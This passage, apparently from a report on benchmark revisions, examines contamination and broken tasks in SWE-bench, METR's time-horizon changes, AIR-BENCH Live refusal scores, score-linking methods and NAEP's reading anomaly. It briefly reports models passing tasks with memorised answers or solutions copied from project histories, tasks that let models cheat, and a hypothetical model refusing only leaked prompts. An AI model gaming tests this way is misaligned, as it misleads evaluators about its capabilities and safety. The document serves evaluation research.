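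Some models appeared to have information that wasn't in the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required an `edit_only` setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included details that seemed to be memorized from the software's release notes. On a 500-task test, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

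To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each conversation ran for 15 turns, and GPT-5 adapted its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the human fix or specific details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked whether it had revealed too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't establish how much this raised any model's score.

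In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It could have deleted the 82 faulty tasks, much as it had done in 2024, but that wouldn't have removed the other tasks from the models' memory.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation within the year, after a second audit. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly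 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

If at least 27.4% of the tasks were broken, at most 72.6% were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Lenient checks explain some of these passes. They were the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents' route, and the main problem in 9.4% according to the engineers. But even a model that passed every sound task and every leniently checked one would have needed another four or five points from tasks with over-strict checks, missing requirements or misleading instructions. It could have got these points by lucky guesses or by finding the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past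 changes.

OpenAI named no successor to SWE-bench Pro. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, because reports and fixes from real projects were never meant to be self-contained exam questions. Old scores on Verified still seem usable for coarse comparisons. A model that solved 50% of the tasks in 2024 was very probably better at them than one that solved 20%. But a gap of one or two points near 80% could easily come from broken tasks or memorized answers.

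Errors like these also affect safety decisions, because OpenAI uses coding results to track dangerous abilities. Over-strict checks make a model look less capable than it is, while leaks and lenient checks make it look more capable. Because the errors can lower or raise a score, no one can correct an old score by adding a fixed number of points.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of ability changed in a different way, mainly because models were running out of difficult tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an even chance of completing. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the whole suite, and fits a curve of this form:

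P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite and on the human time METR assigns to each.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks. Some had confusing instructions, incorrect scoring or an easy way for a model to cheat, and for others the estimate of human time had changed. If all 53 came from the old suite, 102 tasks carried over unchanged, less than half of the new total. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

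Some estimates moved a lot:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The order of these seven models stayed the same, and most of the new estimates fell inside the old margins of error, which were very wide. But the gaps between models changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one, an increase of almost two doublings in the measured progress between them.

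The trend therefore became steeper, with the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one. A maintainer whose hardest tasks were four doublings beyond current models' horizons would expect the test to last about 22 months based on the old estimate and 17 based on the new one.

The change in doubling time may be more than noise, even though the new estimate lies within the old one's margin of error. METR points out that this margin allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites shared many tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. So although METR intended mainly to add more tasks of the same kind, the revision slightly altered what the suite measured. METR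 thought the improvement to the suite justified this change.

METR had also replaced the software that runs the tests. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the other three changed by 17% or less. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either program. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the shifts, which seems right on average. It did not include GPT-5 in this check, so it is harder to tell how much of that model's 55% rise came from the software and how much from the new tasks.

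METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. Of the rest, some were no longer available, the oldest needed major changes to work with the tests, and others were too weak at release to affect the trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 173 minutes on the old suite, ahead of GPT-5's 138, but it had no new estimate when version 1.1 came out. A reader who mistakenly compared its old score with GPT-5's new 214 minutes would have reversed the models' order. METR added a new estimate within a week. It has also kept both series on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so readers can compare scores from the same suite.

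A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised individual time horizons by 28–47%. METR's revision had shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. The choice of tasks therefore seems to affect the trend more than errors in timing people do, although the two analyses don't cover exactly the same models.

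The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Difficulty for models barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates were so unstable. When success rates barely change across a range of task lengths, a small change in the suite can greatly shift the task length at which a model's estimated success rate crosses 50%.

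METR (2026) called the Version 1.1 suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February, soon after the suite appeared. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had affected its measurements, so published numbers could change even though the tasks hadn't. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

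METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update, whose full title ends with the words "getting harder to measure", presents evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tasks include far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

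Longer programming tasks extend the old scale, but tasks that require judgement test a skill the old suite mostly left out. Adding judgement tasks improves coverage, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. However, a model's position on the old suite is a poor predictor of its performance on the new tasks, and some grading now depends on people's opinions instead of automatic checks.

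### AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark

AIR-BENCH 2024 measures how often models refuse harmful requests. Its 314 risk categories are derived from government regulations and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., July 2026) presents a successor that largely updates itself.

The update begins with a program that searches 16 sources of law and policy, including Congress.gov, the EU AI Office and China's internet regulator. A small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, extracts clauses that might describe a risk. Filters discard administrative text and anything that can't be turned into a test, and a person reviews the rest. AI agents then compare each clause with the existing list of risks and either match it to a category or propose a new one, which a person also reviews.

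For each category, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts in the style of randomly chosen characters, and a larger model criticises the drafts. The pipeline keeps five, makes a second version of each that opens with an appeal to authority, and translates them all into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. People can check the prompts at several points, but these checks are optional.

The first run added 21 categories, bringing the total to 335. The new ones include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks and election manipulation using fake media. Coverage clearly improved, but the method can only find risks that a government has already written down. It no longer uses company policies as a source, and it can't reorganise the broader headings without human help.

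The researchers also replaced every old prompt. To measure the effect, they ran 14 models on the old and new English prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses to both sets. A refusal earned 1 point, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. Two models scored 1.00 on both versions. The other twelve models' scores are below.

| Model | AIR-BENCH 2024 | AIR-BENCH Live | Change | Rank among the twelve |
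|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 1 → 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 2 → 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 4 → 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 5 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 6 → 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 7 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 8 → 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 | 9 → 5 |
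| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 11 → 9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 12 → 12 |

The average over 14 models fell by only 0.06, but the ranking changed more, with 15 of the 66 pairs among twelve models swapping places. Some of these swaps mean little, because the English part of the new test has 670 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of up to two or three points, and five models now lie between 0.61 and 0.65. Kimi K2 could plausibly be anywhere from fourth to eighth, but it is very unlikely still to be second, since it is now ten points behind Grok 4.3.

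The new categories can't explain most of Kimi K2's drop, because they make up only 21 of the 335 prompts, or about 6%. Even if Kimi K2 had complied with every request in them, its average on the other 314 would be about 0.66, still 0.15 below its old score. At least three-quarters of the drop therefore came from the rewritten prompts for old categories. Rewriting those prompts changed the overall score far more than the additions that improved coverage could, even though it added no new categories.

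It is unclear why the rewritten prompts affected some models so much more than others. Naphade and colleagues describe the new prompts as harder, especially for more compliant models. But Kimi K2, whose rank fell furthest, was the second least compliant of the twelve models on the old prompts. It may have learned to refuse the stilted phrasing of the 2024 prompts, or even those exact prompts, in which case the new score is more accurate. Alternatively, some rewritten prompts may ask for something less harmful. The same small model wrote the prompts and graded the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on one grader may have introduced bias. Having a panel of people rate the harmfulness of a sample of old and new prompts could help decide between these explanations.

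GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the two perfect scores because filters on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore measure the filters and don't show how the models themselves would have responded. Harder prompts could have lowered the scores only by getting past the filters. The researchers didn't test harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly too. Without these two models, the average fall would have been 0.07.

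Comparing headline scores could mislead readers even more, because the AIR-BENCH Live scores cover four languages and the 2024 benchmark was only in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 on the old test and has a headline score of 0.53 on the new one. Only 0.02 of that difference appears when both tests are in English. The other 0.12 comes from adding languages in which the model refuses less often. That is a real weakness and a good reason to test more languages, but the model may already have had it in 2024.

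### The average shift can mislead

Accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet fell by more than eleven points, and the average score on AIR-BENCH fell by six. The AIR-BENCH revision still disrupted comparisons between models far more, because its scores shifted so differently from model to model. METR's revision was somewhere between the two in its effect on comparisons. The models kept their order, but the gaps between them changed enough to alter the trend.

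Which old results stay usable therefore depends on how they are used. A ranking can stay the same after a large shift if every model's score moves by about the same amount. A trend is only comparable if the gaps between scores also stay the same. Pass marks are the most fragile, because even a uniform shift can change which models pass. If a regulator had required a score of 0.70 on AIR-BENCH, five of the twelve models would have passed on the old prompts and only two on the new ones.

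Error fixes are usually the easiest revisions to deal with, since evaluators can often apply them to stored results, but they can still change scores substantially. The MMLU correction on Hugging Face's leaderboard raised the leading LLaMA model's score sharply and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's. The effects of new items of the same kind are less predictable. The ImageNet and AIR-BENCH researchers both set out to test old abilities or risks with new material, and only the ImageNet ranking largely held.

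Maintainers need to run more than a few models on both versions of a benchmark to learn how a revision changed its difficulty. On AIR-BENCH Live, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o each scored 0.02 lower than on the earlier version, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 0.20 lower. Testing only the first two models would have suggested that the versions were practically interchangeable, and testing only the other two would have suggested that the new version was harder.

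## Can scores from different versions be compared?

Evaluators can often compare scores from two versions of a test if the same models took both or if the versions share some items. They can use this overlap to estimate which score on one version corresponds to a given score on the other, which is called linking.

### A worked conversion

Suppose that maintainers replace the items of a safety test and run three models on both versions, with the same protocol and grader.

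| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Each rise of 0.10 on the old version goes with a rise of 0.08 on the new one, so the slope is 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8. Model A's scores then give the constant, 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.02:

new = 0.8 × old + 0.02

A year later, model D takes only the new version and scores 0.62. Solving the equation for the old score gives

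old = (0.62 − 0.02) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

So D would probably have scored about 0.75 on the old version, between B and C. Someone who compared D's 0.62 with B's published 0.70 would have wrongly concluded that D was worse.

Conversion also magnifies error. If the new version has 500 items, D's score has a standard error of about 0.022, and dividing by 0.8 raises this to 0.027. The 95% range for the converted score is then roughly 0.70 to 0.80, even if the line is exactly right. The line is also reliable only within the range of scores of the models used to draw it. For example, a new score of 0.90 would convert to 1.10, above the test's maximum of 1.

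### Why no formula converts the AIR-BENCH scores

Real models rarely fit a line so neatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.67 and 0.69 on the old English AIR-BENCH prompts, but 0.65 and 0.49 on the new ones. Converting new scores to old ones is no easier. Four models scored between 0.61 and 0.64 on the new prompts, but their old scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. If a later model scores 0.62 on the new prompts, its old-scale equivalent could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

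The straight line that best fits the twelve models with imperfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* is about

new = 1.04 × old − 0.10

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the new scores, but much of that comes from two models: Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored far above the rest, and Mistral Large, which scored far below. Among the other ten models, the old scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The line's predictions are typically off by about 0.08, slightly more than the average shift of 0.07 that it is supposed to correct.

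Even this comparison required rerunning the old prompts, because the results published in 2024 use a different scale. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) reports the share of responses that got full marks for refusing, while the newer study averages all scores, including half marks for evasive answers.

### Linking through shared items

Maintainers can also link two versions that no model has taken in full, as long as the versions have items in common. Suppose that each version has 100 items and that 40 appear in both:

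| | 40 shared items | 60 other items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's models, old version | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| This year's models, new version | 80% | 60% | 68% |

Scores on the whole test fell slightly, but this year's models scored ten points higher on the shared items. If that advantage carries over to the rest of the test, last year's models would have scored about 50% on the 60 new items. The new items are therefore about 20 points harder than the ones they replaced, which is why the overall score fell even though the models improved.

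Kolen writes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, a paper on a US assessment of schoolchildren, that shared items should represent the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time. If the 40 shared items are all about breaking into servers and many of the new ones are about phone fraud, we can infer little about phone fraud from a ten-point gain on the shared items.

Kolen also distinguishes equating from weaker kinds of linking. Equating works for versions built to the same detailed specification, like forms of the SAT, the US college admissions test. It only corrects small differences in difficulty, and colleges can treat the resulting scores as interchangeable. When the content differs substantially, developers can still estimate how the scales relate, but the estimate depends on strong assumptions and may not hold for every group or in later years. Most AI benchmark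 revisions seem closer to this weaker kind of linking. AIR-BENCH Live kept none of the old prompts, so evaluators can link it to the earlier version only through models tested on both.

### Item response theory

Adding ten points to every score is crude, because a ten-point gain is impossible for a model that already scores 95%. Item response theory, the standard statistical approach in educational testing, avoids this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item on a common scale. In a basic form, the probability of a correct answer is

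P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Raising its ability to 2 adds 15 percentage points on the easier item and 23 on the harder one.

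METR's time-horizon curve has the same form. Ability is the logarithm of the horizon, and difficulty is the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, whereas item response theory normally estimates it from test-takers' successes and failures.

The main advantage for linking is that models don't all have to answer the same items. The same success rate counts for more on hard items than on easy ones, and a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. But the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so separate analyses of two versions can produce scales that don't line up. Shared items make it possible to align them. If the shared items come out 0.5 units harder on average in the analysis of the new version, and the units are the same size in both, subtracting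 0.5 from all the new estimates puts them on the old scale.

This only works if a shared item behaves the same way in both versions. According to NAEP's *Context Effects*, the usual models assume that success depends only on ability and the item's own properties, not on its position, the items around it or the time allowed. For an AI test, the same assumption would cover the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. The basic formula also assumes a single underlying ability. If some models refuse stilted requests but comply with natural ones, while others do the reverse, a single level of "refusal ability" can't describe them, even with a more sophisticated curve.

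### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which funded the study. They modelled each score as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

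Their data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model would do little to connect the benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A program then adjusted the other numbers until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It used no information about release dates or computing power.

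On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. These values can be more informative than raw scores, which also depend on the benchmark's difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with α = 3 and a difficulty of 2, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%. With a difficulty of 3, they should score about 1% and 26%. The same gap in capability produces a gap in scores of about 64 points at the lower difficulty and 24 at the higher one.

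Evaluators could use the same method to link two versions of a test by treating each version as a separate benchmark. Suppose the old version has a difficulty of 2 and the new one 2.5, both with α = 3. A model that scores 50% on the new version has a capability of 2.5, which corresponds to a score of 82% on the old one. Unlike a straight line, this curve cannot convert a score to more than 100%.

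The scale reflects at least some real differences in ability. Its capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. The formula also predicted scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

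This is good enough for comparing generations of models but much too rough for deciding whether one model just passes a threshold. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, which a single number can't represent alongside the first. This second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", describes models that are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

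Faults in the data also affect the method's results. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different supporting software for different models. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. And it uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

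A stitched scale can also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested whether theirs could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with no acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate. That seems right for linked safety scores too, especially since the study covered capabilities and did not show that refusals or safeguards fit a single scale.

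### These items, or items like them?

Replacing test items can change a score even if the new items are no harder on average. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%. But if the questions are a sample from a much larger set, 80% is only an estimate of its accuracy on that set, with a standard error of four percentage points. On another 100 questions of the same kind, the model could plausibly score anywhere from 69% to 91%.

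*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A comparison across versions with different questions is nearly always about generalized accuracy, because the maintainers have removed the questions to which the old benchmark accuracy applied. NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

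To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models. A simple version is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = model's ability − question's difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is the item response formula with a = 1, rearranged. What it adds is the treatment of question difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which lets evaluators calculate how much a score would vary with a different draw.

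The researchers tested the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averages, but often had narrower margins of error. The added precision depends on further assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that question writers assigned were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models tested. Maintainers therefore need to try a replacement question on models, and can't assume it is equivalent to the original because an expert gave it the same label.

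The other concerns two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacies task. Replacing the questions would therefore be more likely to change the table score, while running each question more often would do more to steady the fallacies score.

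Generalized accuracy can't make up for a change in what the test covers. It applies to questions like those already in the test, and questions about a newly discovered danger are usually different.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Identical questions can also give misleading results if the conditions around them change. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested national samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. In 1986, its reading results seemed to show a steep drop in two years among 9- and 17-year-olds. The results for 13-year-olds looked normal, as did those in other subjects.

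Officials doubted the drop from the start. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's executive director as saying that the whole world would have noticed so large a decline if it were real. Test publishers and state officials had seen nothing similar. Investigators considered many possible causes, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day when students were taking the test. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not determine from existing data how much the changes to the assessment had contributed.

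Those changes seemed minor. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and answered more questions about their backgrounds. A panel of 15 experts concluded that changes in design and administration had probably caused the drop, perhaps by hurting weaker students most. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

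In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test, a procedure that statisticians call a bridge. If the students who take each version are comparable, any difference between their results comes from the test. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that reading ability had probably declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. This makes Chall's explanation less likely, since changes in teaching would hardly have reversed within two years. But the researchers still didn't fully understand the 1986 results. NAEP declined to report them, and its later list of reading trend years omits 1986.

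The researchers concluded that "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The more specific lesson for AI evaluators is that shared items are not enough to make scores comparable if the protocol around them changes. NAEP now keeps questions together in fixed blocks and prefers to link versions through equivalent groups of students rather than through shared questions alone. AI evaluators have an easier task in one respect, because they can often run last year's model again, while NAEP couldn't bring back the students of 1984.

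### Two assessments side by side

NAEP now has two main programmes. The long-term trend assessment changes as little as possible, while the main assessment follows what schools currently teach. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) traces this arrangement to a 1984 redesign, when NAEP continued a smaller version of the old assessment alongside the new one. Kolen attributes the full separation of the programmes to the reading anomaly.

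| | Long-term trend | Main assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure progress over decades | Measure current knowledge and skills |
| Students | Ages 9, 13 and 17 | Grades 4, 8 and 12 |
| Content | Relatively unchanged since 1990 | Revised about every ten years |
| Questions | Mostly multiple choice | More written answers, problem solving and longer texts |

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) warns that results from the two can't be compared directly, but they can still be checked against each other. The American Institutes for Research's *NAEP Trends* found highly similar average annual changes between 1990 and 2009, except in elementary and middle school mathematics, where both showed improvement but the main assessment showed faster progress.

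Keeping the trend assessment stable has been difficult. Between 1978 and 1988, a science question about acid rain became easier, presumably because the topic was in the news rather than because students had become better at science. NAEP checks whether each question still works as it used to and can drop those that don't, but Kolen points out that a change in the questions is hard to separate from a change in the students. The statistician Harvey Goldstein concluded that absolute trends might not be worth measuring and that comparing groups who take the same test was more useful, but NAEP didn't follow this advice. For AI, following it would mean reporting how models rank on the current version and giving up on a long-run trend.

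NAEP could not keep every series going. It could not link its 1969–70 writing assessment to the one in 1984, and it left science out of the long-term assessment in 2004 because the questions were badly out of date and nobody knew how to write comparable replacements. That year, it also modernised the reading and mathematics tests and ran the old and new formats in parallel. The results differed by only a few points, and NCES's *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* explains that NAEP reports both sets for that year.

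Running two programmes also costs money, and the stable one has been easy to postpone. NAEP twice delayed the long-term assessment planned for 2016, mainly for budgetary reasons. *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the tests behind the results published in June 2026 still include many questions from the 1970s. But K-12 Dive reports that in 2025 NAEP's governing board cut assessments from its schedule, including the next long-term one, due in 2029.

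### When linking fails

Linking fails most dangerously when the shared items have leaked. In the example with 40 shared items, this year's models scored 80% on them, ten points above last year's. If five of those points come from memorised answers, the real improvement is five points, and the new items are 15 points harder than the old ones, not 20. An evaluator who didn't know about the leak would overestimate both the models' improvement and the difficulty of the new items by five points.

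If a model has learned to refuse only the prompts shared between versions of a refusal test, linking would make the new prompts look unusually hard and raise the model's score, excusing unsafe behaviour. Evaluators can look for shared items whose difficulty has changed much more than the rest, but this doesn't work well if most of the shared items have leaked. Keeping test items secret helps to prevent the problem. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data that developers can't access, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes.

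Linking versions through models fails when the old models are no longer available. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can store a copy and run it years later, but they may not respond to a revision as other models do. On AIR-BENCH, the scores of six models with public weights, from Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, fell by an average of 0.11 when the prompts changed. The average drop was 0.02 for five models available only through company servers, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Linking through the first group alone would have greatly overestimated how much harder the new prompts were for the second.

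Having too few models in the overlap causes a similar problem. The shifts of the twelve AIR-BENCH models had a standard deviation of about 0.075. If evaluators drew three models at random from such a group, their estimate of the average shift would have a standard error of about 0.04. With twelve models it would be about 0.02, and getting it down to 0.01 would take more than 50. Even then, an individual model's shift could be 0.15 above or below the average, and testing more models wouldn't reduce that spread.

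Linking can't supply scores for skills that the old version of a test didn't measure. For example, if a hacking test adds phone fraud, there are no old fraud scores to convert. Evaluators can link the hacking scores and start a new series for fraud. They could also estimate a relation between the old and new totals, but it would hold only as long as skill at hacking and skill at fraud kept rising together in the same way.

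Filters around a model can make the link between versions look stronger than it is. A straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in scores across twelve models, and 89% when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose perfect AIR-BENCH scores came from filters, are included. In the original benchmark, when the safety filter built into Google's Gemini models returned an error, the evaluators counted it as a refusal without consulting the grader. If a company changes or removes such a filter between two runs, the score can change even though the model and the prompts are the same. Evaluators should therefore record whether the model or a filter blocked each request, and leave out fully filtered models when estimating how prompt difficulty has changed.

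## How do NIST and ISO revise their standards?

Standards bodies have spent decades revising documents that thousands of organisations depend on, far longer than AI benchmarks have existed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 167 national standards bodies as members and publishes many of its technology standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). NIST writes standards and guidance for US government and industry, and also contributes to ISO's work. They take from less than three months to almost 18 years to revise a document, depending largely on the type of document.

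### ISO's slow path

Experts on ISO's committees of national bodies draft its standards, and the committees' members vote on them. The rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, changed in October 2026, but most current standards went through the older procedure.

Under ISO's previous rules (ISO/IEC, 2024), every International Standard had to undergo a "systematic review" within five years of publication. National bodies had 20 weeks to vote on whether to confirm the standard unchanged, revise it, amend part of it or withdraw it. If fewer than five countries had adopted or used the standard, the committee was supposed to withdraw it. If members objected to the proposed outcome, the committee had up to six months after the vote to decide. A revision then became a new project, which could take 36 months on the slowest of ISO's three timetables.

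| Step | Longest time | Time since the last edition |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the review | 5 years | 5 years |
| Vote by national bodies | 20 weeks | 5 years 5 months |
| Final decision by the committee | 6 months | 5 years 11 months |
| Drafting, approval and publication | 36 months | 8 years 11 months |

So a committee that used all the time available would publish a new edition after almost nine years. An extension, which could then add nine months, would make it more than nine and a half.

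In practice, revisions can take even longer. ISO/IEC 27004 is guidance on measuring how well an organisation's information security works, and its current edition dates from 2016. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2024), the joint subcommittee for information security, approved a revision with a target publication date of December 2027. If the subcommittee meets that date, the two editions will be eleven years apart. The plan allows a year between main drafts. The subcommittee also confirmed a 2021 Technical Specification without changing it, so a scheduled review doesn't necessarily produce an update.

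### The new rules

ISO/IEC (2026) replaced the systematic review with stability dates, until which users can expect a document to stay the same. The committee chooses each date according to how mature the subject is and what changes it expects, and must review the document before that date. One of the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed similarly estimated an expiry date for each of his datasets.

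The maximum periods also changed:

| Document | Purpose | 2024 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
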